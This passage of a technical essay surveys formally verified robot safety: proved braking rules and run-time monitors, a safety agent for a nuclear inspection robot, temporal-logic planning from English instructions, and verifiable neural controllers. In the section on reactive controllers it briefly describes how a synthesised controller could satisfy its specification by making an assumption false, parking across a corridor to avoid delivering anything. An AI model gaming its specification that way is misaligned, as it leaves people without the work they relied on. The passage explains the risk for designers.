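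Passive safety still allows the robot to stop right in front of someone who can no longer avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, in which the robot leaves enough room for the obstacle to react and brake too. If a person walking at 1 metre per second needs half a second to react and slows at 1 m/s², the robot must leave another metre, or 2.91 metres in total. The theorem shows only that the person could stop in time, so a collision is still possible if they don't brake.

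A robot that never moves satisfies all these safety properties, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that the robot can get somewhere. If it approaches a waypoint at 0.5 metres per second with *b* = 1 m/s² and a control period of 0.1 seconds, it can stop inside the target area provided that area is more than 17.5 centimetres long. With a control period of 0.5 seconds, the area must be more than 37.5 centimetres long, so a robot with a slower controller also stops less precisely. They also proved that the robot can cross an intersection, assuming that the other vehicle keeps moving, because a vehicle parked in the middle could block the robot forever.

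### From the formula to machine code

ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, derives run-time monitors from the proved model to check that the real robot behaves as the model does. In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the model could have produced the change from the previous values of position, speed and the other variables to the latest ones. A controller monitor checks commands before the robot carries them out, and a physics monitor checks afterwards that the world behaved as the proof assumed.

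*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out a remaining gap. ModelPlex's conditions are correct mathematics about real numbers, which a robot's processor can't represent exactly. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, closed this gap with a chain of tools:

1. A person proves the model safe in KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera.
2. ModelPlex generates a wrapper around the robot's ordinary, unverified controller. The wrapper tests each command and substitutes a safe one, such as stopping, if the test fails. KeYmaera X proves the wrapper safe too.
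3. The wrapper's arithmetic changes from real numbers to 32-bit whole numbers, with a lower and an upper bound for every quantity. If the bounds are too loose to settle a comparison, the answer is "unknown" and the wrapper treats the test as failed. The researchers proved in another theorem prover, Isabelle/HOL, that any test that comes out true this way is also true of the real numbers.
4. The result becomes a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has its own correctness proof, and then machine code.

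The wrapper is a Simplex design like those that protect aircraft, except that its switch is derived from the safety proof rather than written by hand. Bohrer and colleagues also had a separately verified program recheck KeYmaera X's proofs, so that they relied less on KeYmaera X itself. The recheck took 6.5 seconds for their example.

A user must still trust the cores of two theorem provers (about 12,000 lines), the software that solves the arithmetic, and a small hand-written parser. The user must also trust that the unverified controller can't write to the wrapper's memory, which a verified kernel such as seL4 could enforce. The proof also doesn't cover the programs that read the sensor and drive the motors.

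### Driving a small robot at an obstacle

Bohrer and colleagues tested the chain on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot built around a Raspberry Pi computer. Because its top speed is only 25 centimetres per second and it stops within about 2.5 centimetres, they used a simpler model than the one above, in which the robot sets its speed directly and stops instantly. This reduces the rule to one condition, that the robot may drive only if its distance from the obstacle is at least ε times its top speed. They also generated a wrapper for a model with acceleration, but did not report testing it on a robot.

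A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the laser distance sensor had only a slow Python driver. At the longest cycle and top speed, the required distance is 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 centimetres, which hardly matters for a robot this slow. For the linen cart at 1 metre per second, the same delay would raise the required distance to 0.99 metres and account for nearly half of it.

The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove straight at it at 10, 15, 20 or 25 centimetres per second. The researchers tried two unverified controllers:

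- One kept a steady speed and stopped when it should. It never violated the controller monitor, and the robot stopped about 3 centimetres short, a margin for errors in the sensor and motors.
- The other deliberately jumped to top speed near the obstacle. The monitor rejected the command, and the wrapper began to stop the robot about 4.6 centimetres away. The robot came to rest at about 2.6 centimetres.

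When the obstacle moved away, the robot followed it and stopped close to the obstacle's final position. When the obstacle approached, the robot stopped before reaching it. In simulations, the researchers added sensor errors and a malicious obstacle. Small errors caused no alarm, while large errors and the malicious obstacle set off the physics monitor.

In these tests, the wrapper let a good controller finish its task and stopped a bad one. Bohrer and colleagues plotted individual runs and did not report how often they repeated them, so the tests give no failure rate. The course was also a straight line, where a robot has little opportunity to depart from its model.

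### Faster driving in a simulator

In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) handled curves and acceleration, but only in a car simulator called AirSim. They also changed the specification to require that the car stay within 1 metre of a planned path and obey speed limits at the waypoints. A separate planner was responsible for choosing a path free of obstacles. A person had to intervene 279 times in the safety proof and 589 times in the proof that the car could reach its waypoints. A computer can now replay the two proofs in 23 and 73 seconds, respectively.

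The researchers compared amateur human drivers with a crude controller that steered hard left or hard right, and with three controllers that steered in proportion to the error. The table gives the average speed and the failure rate of the physics monitor for all but the middle of the three proportional controllers.

| Course | Hard left or right | Proportional, slowest | Proportional, fastest | Human |
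|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 4.3 m/s, 36.8% | 6.3 m/s, 8.2% | 12.6 m/s, 14% | 9.9 m/s, 41.3% |
| Tight turns | 3.8 m/s, 18.6% | 4.0 m/s, 4.0% | 4.7 m/s, 11% | 9.7 m/s, 21.1% |
| Wide, fast curves | Did not finish | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 29.5 m/s, 66% | 28.9 m/s, 48% |

Commands failed the controller monitor far less often, at most 4.7% of the time. When a command fails, the wrapper replaces it with one that the theorem covers. A physics monitor failure is more serious because an assumption of the theorem may be false, so the car brakes without the full guarantee.

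Bohrer and colleagues attribute the failures to cars straying from the path and to the simulator's physics being more complicated than the model. They report no actual safety violations and conclude that the guarantees apply most of the time. That conclusion is fair for the well-tuned controllers on the two slower courses. But on the fast course, the physics monitor failed 66% of the time with every proportional controller, so the car's good record there is mostly a test result, not a consequence of the proof. On the course with medium turns, doubling the speed raised the failure rate from 8.2% to 14%. A tolerance wider than 1 metre would presumably produce fewer alarms, but the planner would then have to find wider clear paths.

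### Slopes, skids and missed obstacles

Mitsch and colleagues proved versions of the rule that allow for errors in position, speed and braking, provided an engineer can put a limit on those errors. An error of up to 3 centimetres in the robot's position adds 3 centimetres to the required distance. If slippery floors can halve the cart's braking, the required distance at 1 metre per second and ε = 0.1 seconds rises from 0.71 to about 1.3 metres.

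Uneven ground can make such a limit very restrictive. Suppose the cart's brakes slow it by 1 m/s² on a level floor, and it goes down a ramp that drops one metre in twelve. Gravity cancels about 0.81 m/s² of the braking, so the cart needs 2.7 metres to stop from 1 metre per second instead of 0.5. The theorem still holds if the engineer sets *b* to 0.19 m/s², but the cart must then allow for the ramp's longer stopping distance even in level corridors. If the engineer instead varies *b* with the terrain, safety depends on the cart having accurate information about where the ramps are.

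The model assumes that the robot moves in the direction it is pointing, so no choice of *b* describes a robot skidding sideways. The proved rule is therefore least applicable at high speed on slippery, rough terrain. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Ahn, 2019) notes that control is difficult in these conditions, and that the learning methods people use for it often lack any notion of safety.

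The GoPiGo3's sensor detected obstacles only about 94% of the time. A missed wall looks like a long distance, not a slightly inaccurate one, and the physics monitor raised an alarm if the remaining distance was too short. If the sensor missed the wall just as the robot came within 5.5 centimetres, both monitors' checks could pass and the robot could hit the wall before the next reading. A second sensor of a different type would help more with this problem than a better proof.

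*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from the same line of research, describes ways to update a model from data about how the system behaved, then derive new control logic from the updated equations so that the original safety properties still hold. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, Bohrer and collaborators later rebuilt the verified-execution method on constructive hybrid games, a different mathematical foundation, to make it more robust and extend it to more kinds of model.

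Commercial tools start from the program. SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada in which programmers attach contracts to their code and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, has been demonstrating the language on a model Mars rover. *Demonstrating SPARK with a Mars Rover (Part 4)* (Electronic Design, 2026) is the company's own account of formalising the rover's safety. A SPARK contract can state that the code brakes whenever the distance falls below the value given by a formula. SPARK has no built-in model of how a vehicle moves, so someone still has to show that the formula is right for the rover and the ground it drives on.

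## Robots whose decisions are kept in a checkable symbolic program

The proved braking rule determines only whether a robot may keep moving. A robot that inspects a building or fetches things for people also has to choose what to do next. Engineers can check those choices more easily if they separate them from the software that interprets camera images and drives the motors. They write the decisions as a small program over symbols that are each true or false at any moment, such as "obstacle too close" or "holding the book". Researchers at the University of Manchester have done this for a robot that inspects nuclear sites, and a group at Brown University has done it for robots that follow instructions in ordinary English.

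### Checking an agent program by running it

The belief-desire-intention agent is a well-developed kind of decision program. Its beliefs are its stored facts about the world, its desires are the goals it has to achieve, and its intentions are the plans it is carrying out. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a condition for using it. In the hospital's linen cart, the stored facts might be that ward 3 is waiting and that the main corridor is blocked. One plan might be to take the back lift if a delivery is due and the main corridor is blocked. If the cart takes the lift, anyone can look up the plan it followed and the facts that met the plan's condition.

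In their 2023 book *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher describe how they verify that an agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. Checking whether those beliefs are true requires other methods.

Model checking normally requires a hand-written model, which may differ from the real program. A model checker called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this problem by executing the agent program itself and following each possibility wherever more than one thing could happen next. An artificial environment replaces the sensors and adds or withholds beliefs at random, and the checker tries every outcome of those random choices. Sharygina and colleagues used a similar environment for the NASA arm controller. State explosion is still a problem, so an agent with few beliefs is much easier to check.

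### An inspection robot with an agent that can stop it

Robots could inspect parts of nuclear sites where radiation is dangerous to people. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) worked with the Scout Mini, a four-wheeled commercial robot made by AgileX. Its ordinary navigation software estimates the robot's position on a map, plans a path and sends speed commands to the wheels. Nobody has verified that software. A separate agent monitors the laser scanner and enforces one requirement, that the robot stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

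The agent's only plan is to order a stop when the belief *too_close* appears and then add the belief *stopped*. An interceptor program sits between the navigation software and the wheels. It passes speed commands on unchanged until the agent orders a stop, and then replaces them with a speed of zero. This arrangement is similar to the safety controllers used on aircraft, but smaller.

The researchers entered the requirement in FRET, the tool that Farrell and colleagues had used for the debris-catching arm. It produced the formula

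G (*too_close* → F *stopped*)

G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment", so the formula requires that whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped. AJPF confirmed that the agent program satisfies this requirement. The researchers also modelled the interceptor in the language Dafny and proved that it sends a speed of zero after a stop order and otherwise passes commands on unchanged.

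Because the formula uses "eventually" rather than "immediately", a robot that stopped an hour later would satisfy it, and AJPF cannot express a deadline. The 5-centimetre threshold also ignores speed. If the robot had the linen cart's brakes and took a tenth of a second to react, it could stop within 5 centimetres only if it were moving at about 0.23 metres per second or slower. A fixed distance is therefore safe only with a speed limit.

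The belief *stopped* also doesn't show that the robot has stopped, because the plan adds it after giving the order, without measuring whether the wheels have stopped. The code that Benjumea and colleagues print for the artificial environment supplies only *stopped* at random, not *too_close*. If the complete environment doesn't supply *too_close* either, the formula is true only because its condition never arises during the check. The conclusion is probably still right, since a one-plan program is easy to check by reading, but in that case the model checker would have added no evidence for it.

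The Dafny proof also has a gap, because it covers a model of the interceptor, while the real one is written in Python. According to the paper, normal driving resumes once the stop signals end, but in the Dafny model the robot stays still until a message cancels the stop.

### Trials with moved obstacles

The researchers gave the robot a mission with three inspection points and a return to the start, first in a simulated nuclear store and then in a laboratory with cones and barrels. In the simulation, the agent intervened so often that the researchers adjusted the navigation software to keep its paths away from obstacles, but the agent still had to intervene several times. In the laboratory, they moved some obstacles away from their mapped positions and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped "in all cases" when it detected an obstacle within the threshold, but the paper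 doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't estimate a failure rate from this result.

Neither the proofs nor the trials establish that the sensed distance is correct. If the scanner misses a glass door, the agent never forms the belief *too_close*, so it does nothing and the robot drives into the door, even though the agent has behaved as verified. Benjumea and colleagues say that their guarantees cover the agent's internal decisions, but not perception errors, message delays or the behaviour of the motors.

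They also concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do what the agent does now. The case for an agent rests on more complex responses that a cut-off can't perform. For example, a robot that stops beside a strong radiation source is not in a safe state, so a later version might need to find its way back to the door. Model checking would also be less trivial for a longer program with several plans.

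### Why nuclear practice favours a separate safety system

The nuclear, chemical, and oil and gas industries already use safety instrumented functions, which are devices or programs that act when a dangerous condition arises. They keep these functions separate from the equipment that runs the plant, so that a single fault is less likely to disable both. If a robot's navigation software steers at an obstacle on one mission in 100, and the safety agent fails to stop the robot one time in 100, the robot crashes on one mission in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But if both systems rely on the same laser scanner, and it goes blind near an obstacle on one mission in 1,000, the robot crashes about ten times as often, and a better safety agent would not prevent the added crashes.

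In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues say that the control and safety systems of a nuclear inspection robot must be physically separate, with enough redundancy to be reliable. The Safe-ROS prototype does not meet this requirement because its two systems share the robot, the scanner and the computing hardware. However, the agent runs in Java and the navigation software in Python and C++, so one programming error is less likely to affect both. Benjumea and colleagues want a final version to have separate processors and additional sensors.

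The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have jointly published principles for using AI. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports that these principles call for separation in the design, so that faults stay contained and people can trace how the system reached a decision. The paper's example is a safety wrapper for an imaginary inspection mission. The wrapper lets the robot patrol at full speed, slows it when radiation passes one threshold, and halts it for retrieval when radiation passes a higher one. In the slower and halted modes, it ignores operator commands.

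The model of this wrapper has only 209 reachable states because it leaves out images, maps and motor control. A model checker confirmed that the model never gets stuck and always responds the same way to the same events.

Outsiders can also find mistakes in a small symbolic specification, which they could not do in the millions of numbers that make up a neural network. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. The formula beside it means instead that, with probability one, there will be some moment when radiation is at the warning level and the robot is in the slower mode. A robot that ignored nine warnings and slowed down at the tenth would satisfy it. The right formula would resemble the one for Safe-ROS, with "warning" in place of *too_close* and "slower mode" in place of *stopped*. The researchers' separate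 requirement that each radiation reading must lead to the matching speed command does express the intention.

### "Fetch the book, never entering the kitchen"

Formulas with operators such as G and F belong to temporal logic, which describes how facts may change over time. Suppose *book* means that the robot has delivered the book and *kitchen* means that the robot is in the kitchen. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the instruction "fetch the book, never entering the kitchen" becomes

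F *book* ∧ G ¬*kitchen*

The robot must deliver the book at some point and must be outside the kitchen at every moment. The second half can never be confirmed by watching, because a robot that has stayed out of the kitchen for a year could still go in tomorrow. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a doctoral thesis at Brown, gives a version for tasks that end:

(¬*kitchen*) U (*book* ∧ ¬*kitchen*)

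U means "until", so the robot must stay out of the kitchen up to and including the moment it delivers the book, and may go in afterwards. Writing the formula forces somebody to decide whether the person who gave the instruction meant this.

A computer can turn this formula into a state machine with three states, called "fetching", "done" and "failed". Entering the kitchen before the delivery leads to "failed", and delivering the book outside the kitchen leads to "done". To generate a plan, the computer combines this machine with a model of the home. With five rooms, two possibilities for whether the robot is carrying the book, and three machine states, there are at most 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. The computer searches these for a path from the start to "done".

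Model checking uses a similar search to look for a violation in an existing system. Here the search produces the plan, so the plan satisfies the formula by construction, but only within the model. If the map shows the kitchen in the wrong place, the robot may still walk into the kitchen.

### Controllers that react

If doors can close and people can call a robot away, the robot needs a controller with a suitable response to everything its surroundings might do, rather than a fixed path. Finding such a controller is like solving a board game in which the robot must have a winning reply to every move its surroundings make.

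For unrestricted temporal logic this is usually hopeless, because the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (2009), Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas therefore accepted a restriction. They used a fragment of the logic called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1, in which every specification has the form "if these assumptions about the surroundings hold, then the robot guarantees the following". Both sides may contain only three kinds of statement:

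- what is true at the start
- what may change from one step to the next
- what must happen again and again

For the linen cart, one assumption might be that a closed corridor door always opens again. The guarantees might be that the cart never enters the corridor while the fire alarm is ringing, and that it keeps returning to every ward. The worst-case calculation time now grows with the cube of the number of states. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so it can still make the calculation eight times as long.

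Some requirements don't fit this restricted pattern. A designer can't directly require the cart to eventually park in its dock and stay there forever. A rule that depends on the past, such as "after visiting the isolation ward, go nowhere except the laundry", needs an extra symbol to record the visit. Many everyday robot tasks still fit the pattern.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues then linked each step of the generated controller to a low-level motion controller that drives the robot from one region of the map to the next without entering any other region. The proof about the symbols therefore also holds for the continuous motion, as long as the map is right and the motion controllers work.

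A specification is called unrealisable if no controller can meet it in every situation the assumptions allow. For example, no controller can guarantee deliveries to ward 3 if the only route there has a door that someone may keep shut forever. The designer learns this before the cart reaches the hospital, and can drop the guarantee, build another route, or assume that the door will open again.

Adding assumptions is risky because the robot may be able to satisfy its specification by making one of them false. Suppose the designer of a linen cart assumes that nothing blocks the corridor forever. The cart could make this assumption false by parking across the corridor for good. Since the specification requires nothing when an assumption is false, the cart would satisfy it without delivering any linen.

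### Turning English into formulas

Few people who want a book fetched can write temporal logic. Quartey, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiably Following Complex Robot Instructions with Foundation Models*, let foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, do the translation. Their system, LIMP, works in four steps:

1. The robot tours the building and makes a three-dimensional map from its camera images.
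2. A language model translates the instruction into a formula whose symbols correspond to three abilities: being near an object, picking it up and releasing it.
3. A vision model finds every object that might be meant, and the system uses eight spatial relations, such as "between" and "in front of", to pick out the right one.
4. A planner turns the formula into a state machine and finds a path through it, treating forbidden areas as obstacles.

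Before the robot moves, LIMP can translate the state machine back into English, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding.

One of its examples is an instruction to bring a green toy to a whiteboard while watching out for another robot. LIMP's formula for this is

F (A ∧ F (B ∧ F (C ∧ ¬D ∧ F E)))

where A means being near the toy, B picking it up, C being near the whiteboard, D being near the other robot, and E releasing the toy. Read strictly, the formula forbids the robot from being near the other robot only at the moment when it reaches the whiteboard. It could brush past the other robot on the way. LIMP's planner is stricter than its formula, because it treats the area around the other robot as an obstacle for that whole leg of the journey. The outcome is what the user wanted, but part of the credit belongs to the planner, and a different planner that satisfied the same formula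 might not be as careful.

The researchers tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. They compared it with NLMap-SayCan, in which a language model chooses the steps directly, and with Code-as-Policies, in which a language model writes a program for the robot. All three systems used the same language model, the same method of locating objects and the same path planner. The table gives the share of instructions for which each system produced a plan that met every requirement.

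| Type of instruction | Number | NLMap-SayCan | Code-as-Policies | LIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed object descriptions | 24 | 75% | 46% | 79% |
| Indirect or complex language | 25 | 96% | 68% | 76% |
| Simple commands | 25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Complex order of events | 37 | 35% | 38% | 65% |
| Complex order and spatial descriptions | 39 | 38% | 38% | 79% |

Across all 150 instructions, LIMP succeeded on about 79%, NLMap-SayCan on 63% and Code-as-Policies on 55%. LIMP's lead comes almost entirely from the last two rows, where the instructions contain rules such as never using the lift after seeing the front desk. The other systems found sensible sequences of steps but often broke a rule.

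LIMP did worse when instructions left details unstated. One such instruction was to put something on the sofa for a person who likes fruit. NLMap-SayCan could guess which fruit would be suitable, but LIMP's translation needs an object it can name in a formula.

LIMP's plans put events in the wrong order for 12 of the 76 instructions in the last two rows. In such cases, a planner that is correct by construction can still carry out the wrong task. These figures exclude user corrections, which Quartey and colleagues report improve the results after a few exchanges. All the systems used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would probably make fewer translation errors. That would help the competing systems too, so LIMP's lead might shrink.

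LIMP can handle only tasks that end, and it assumes that nothing moves after the robot has made its map. The robot breaks this assumption whenever it picks something up. Quartey addresses this in the thesis with REALM, which updates the map after each planned action. In a test with two instructions, REALM found a ball within 2 centimetres of where its earlier plan should have left it, and 3.7 metres from where the original map showed it. But the robot's movements were simulated and the images of the changed scene were artificial, so the test doesn't show what happens when a real gripper drops an object.

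### Learned skills that predict their own effects

LIMP's planner needs the robot's skills to be supplied in advance. A robot can instead learn a skill from human demonstrations, but the result is usually a network that turns camera images into movements without showing a planner what those movements will achieve. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition*, Quartey, Castro and colleagues (2026) trained networks to produce both movements and predicates that describe what the movements will achieve. They call these skills Predicate-Action Skills, or PACTS.

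A predicate is a statement about the world that is true or false, such as "the door is open". For each of the next few moments, a PACTS network generates a movement and a number between 0 and 1 for every predicate. The system counts a predicate as true if its number is above 0.5. The network generates both together because the same scene may allow several movements with different results. For example, pushing a block from the left may line it up with its target, while pushing it from the right may jam it against a wall. If the movements and predicates came from separate networks, one might generate the push from the right while the other predicted the result of the push from the left.

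An ordinary planning program then chains the skills together, based on what must be true before each skill starts and what should be true afterwards. In one simulated task, PushBarrier, the robot had to press a button to open a door and then push two blocks through to their targets. The researchers gave it a new goal that involved only one block, and closed the door while the robot was pushing. This changed the predicates, so the planner chose the door-opening skill again, and the robot finished the task without further training.

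The researchers also trained single networks for whole tasks and compared PACTS with networks that produce only movements. They used two training methods and two network designs, and included two simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboMimic benchmark as a harder test. The maximum score is 1.

| Training method and network | PushBarrier, movements only | PushBarrier, PACTS | Kitchen tasks, movements only | Kitchen tasks, PACTS |
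|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, UNet | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Diffusion, Transformer | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Flow matching, UNet | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Flow matching, Transformer | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

In the best PushBarrier setting, a network with separate outputs for movements and predicates scored 0.77. PACTS also predicted the predicates more accurately in that setting, with 94% accuracy compared with 89% for that network and 79% for a network that predicted only predicates.

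Each score is an average of only seven runs. Most of the differences on PushBarrier are no larger than expected from chance, although PACTS scored highest in all four settings. A physical robot also packed coloured cubes into a container, but the researchers present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

For verification, the predicates have a weakness that the scores don't measure. The planner decides whether a skill has worked from predictions that the network made before it saw the result. Quartey warns that these predictions are not independent measurements of success. New camera images inform the next prediction, which is how the robot detected the closed door, but a single faulty network could still fail at a task and report that it had succeeded. Nuclear regulators want separate systems to avoid this kind of shared failure. A pressure sensor in the gripper, for instance,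 could confirm that the robot is holding a cube.

### What symbols cost in breadth of skill

People still have to define the symbols by hand, including LIMP's three abilities and eight spatial relations and the predicates for every PACTS task. If they leave out something important, such as whether a shelf is stable, the planner can't take it into account. Such planners also usually treat any fact they have no record of as false, so a robot that fails to detect a wet floor plans as though the floor were dry.

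A limited vocabulary is less of a drawback if users can extend it safely. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues also describes Care-O-bot, a domestic robot whose behaviours are groups of rules. Users can build new behaviours, but only from actions the robot already has, and researchers have added support for checking these behaviours as users enter them.

Purely learned robots don't need such a list. Quartey describes two systems published in 2025, OpenVLA and π0, that turn language and camera images directly into motor commands. OpenVLA learned from demonstrations on a variety of robots, and engineers can adapt it to new ones. To add a task, they can supply more demonstrations instead of defining new symbols. But these systems are hard to inspect because they produce no intermediate formula or plan that shows how the robot has understood its instructions.

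On the kitchen tasks, the networks that produced only movements scored 0.97 on average, against 0.92 for PACTS. This gap is a rough measure of how much the symbols reduce performance. The reduction is modest, but it comes from two tasks with 200 demonstrations each, which is weak evidence about a robot that has to cope with thousands of different objects. LIMP's result on indirect requests, 76% against 96%, suggests that the reduction is larger when people speak loosely.

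Symbols also let a robot do a wider range of tasks than a learned network could from the same demonstrations. The cube-packing robot learned from demonstrations in which a person packed all four cubes. Because the researchers split these into four skills with known effects, the planner could pack any of the 15 possible selections of cubes without new demonstrations. A single network trained on the whole task would have seen no examples of stopping after only the red and yellow cubes.

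Checking times are harder to compare because Benjumea and colleagues report none for their agent. A program with one plan should take very little time to check. The time grows quickly as programmers add beliefs and plans, and running the real program takes longer per state than searching a simplified model. Designers therefore have a reason to keep the decision program small, but this leaves more of the robot's behaviour to components that the check does not cover.

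I think keeping a robot's decisions in a separate symbolic program is worth its drawbacks where the rules are few and breaking one is serious, as at a nuclear site. The case is weaker for a household robot, because most of what can go wrong happens at a level of detail the symbols don't describe. For example, a learned skill can crush a glass while picking it up, even though the plan is correct and every predicate in it comes true.

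## Neural controllers trained so that they can be proved stable or safe

To rule out failures in a learned skill, such as crushing a glass, engineers have to verify the neural network that moves the robot. Whether they can do so depends largely on how they train it. Researchers have tried training a network so that a checker has fewer cases to consider, replacing the network with a decision tree that imitates it, and training the network together with a second function that can be used to prove it stable.

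### Why an ordinary network is hard to check

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, sums the results and adds a constant. In a common design, it then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Two such units are enough for a speed controller for the hospital's linen cart. If *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, let the speed in metres per second be

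speed = ReLU(*d* − 1) − ReLU(*d* − 2)

The cart stands still within a metre of an obstacle, speeds up steadily between one and two metres, and drives at 1 metre per second beyond that. Suppose a verifier wants to prove that it never goes faster. As long as each unit stays either on (positive) or off (zero), the formula is a straight line and easy to check, so the verifier can go through the combinations:

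| First unit | Second unit | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Up to 1 m | 0 |
| On | Off | 1 to 2 m | *d* − 1, so at most 1 |
| On | On | Over 2 m | (*d* − 1) − (*d* − 2) = 1 |
| Off | On | None | Impossible |

A network with *n* undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check. With a hundred such units, a computer checking a billion cases per second could take 40 trillion years. Good verifiers skip most cases, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every instance of such a problem quickly.

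Limiting the input range reduces the number of cases. If the obstacle is between 1.5 and 3 metres away, *d* − 1 is between 0.5 and 2, so the first unit must be on. The second could be on or off, which leaves two cases. If the obstacle is between 2.5 and 4 metres away, both units must be on, which leaves one case.

The verifier also needs tight limits on each unit's output. Between 2.5 and 4 metres, the first unit's output is between 1.5 and 3, and the second's is between 0.5 and 2. Subtracting these ranges gives a speed anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, although the true speed is exactly 1. The range is too wide because the subtraction treats the outputs as independent, when both depend on the same distance, *d*. A better calculation keeps *d* in the formula, where it cancels out.

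The verifier can also cut the input range into pieces and calculate limits for each piece. With 15 pieces, each 10 centimetres wide, even the crude method gives a speed between 0.9 and 1.1. Cutting each input of an eight-input controller into 15 pieces gives about 2.6 billion combinations, so the number of inputs matters a great deal in what follows.

### Rewarding units that stay on one side

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers, rather than robot controllers, to have fewer undecided units. For each image of a handwritten digit, they tried to prove that changing every pixel by up to a tenth of the brightness scale could not change the network's answer.

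During training, the researchers calculated a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each unit's total, and added a penalty of −tanh(1 + *lu*). If both limits have the same sign, the unit is settled and *lu* is positive. The penalty is about −1 for a unit whose total runs from 1 to 2, and 0.76 for one whose total runs from −1 to 2, so training pushes each total to one side of zero. The researchers also set small weights to zero, which leaves the verifier with fewer variables.

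| Training, each row adding to the last | Ordinary accuracy | Undecided units | Images proved | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On deliberately altered images | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19% | 2,970 s |
| Small weights pushed to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 89% | 11.7 s |
| Switch removed from units that rarely use it | 98.94% | 278 | 92% | 6.4 s |
| Penalty on undecided units | 98.68% | 101 | 94% | 0.5 s |

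The verifier had an hour per image in the first row, which covers only 100 images, and two minutes per image in the others.

The loss of half a percentage point of accuracy is small compared with this improvement. But most of the gain came from the simpler weights, not the new penalty. The penalty made solving 13 times as fast, but the verifier also has to set up each problem first. Including setup, the average time fell about threefold, from 16 seconds to 5.5.

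The penalty reduced accuracy more on a harder task, recognising small colour photographs. With the largest permitted changes to the images, it raised the share of images with a proof from 7% to 20% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 51% to 40%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a good classifier for these photographs may need more undecided units.

These results date from 2018, and verifiers have improved since. The proofs also cover only small changes to particular images, whereas a robot's controller has to work in every state the robot might reach.

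### A decision tree that imitates the network

In a decision tree, the result of each test, such as whether an obstacle is closer than one metre, leads either to another test or to an action. A tree with 769 nodes has only 385 endpoints, and a list of simple comparisons describes the path to each.

Good trees are hard to learn by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore used a trained network as the teacher. Their method, VIPER, works in rounds:

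1. The network performs the task, and VIPER records each state and the action the network chose.
2. A standard algorithm fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree performs the task and gets into states that the network might have avoided. VIPER records what the network would have done there.
4. VIPER fits a new tree to all the records, giving more weight to states in which a wrong action would be costly.

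The researchers repeated the last two steps and kept the best tree. The weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while an older method without the weighting needed one with 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues had no equations for the original Pong, so they could not prove that their decision tree would win. They could calculate how far the inputs could shift without changing the tree's move, which took under three seconds for each of five game states. A leading verifier of the time, doing the same calculation for a neural network, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of those states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

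They could prove more about a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes got a perfect score in testing, but the checker then found a case where a ball starting near the edge of the screen made the paddle waver and miss. The researchers could fix this either by adding one question at the top of the tree or by lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine. With either repair, the checker proved in under five seconds that the paddle never misses, provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a minimum. Lengthening the paddle is a physical design choice, like gearing a cart to limit its speed.

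The original network did not fail on that ball, so the imitation may have introduced the fault. Nobody knows whether the original network has faults of its own.

The third task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. A tree with a single question got a perfect score, but the proof that the pole stays up covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Stability also requires the pole and cart to settle at their target. Neither the tree nor the network was stable, because a perfect score required only that the pole not fall. To get a stable tree, the researchers had to use a conventional controller as the teacher. They then proved that this tree was stable for small deviations, including a tilt of up to about 1.7 degrees, again using approximate equations.

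On a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes and scored 4% lower than the network (4,014 against 4,189), and the researchers did not prove anything about it. Trees this large also lose the usual advantage of being easy for people to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people can't follow the calculations in a deep VIPER tree themselves, even though a computer can always list the rules that led to an action.

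### An energy that falls at every step

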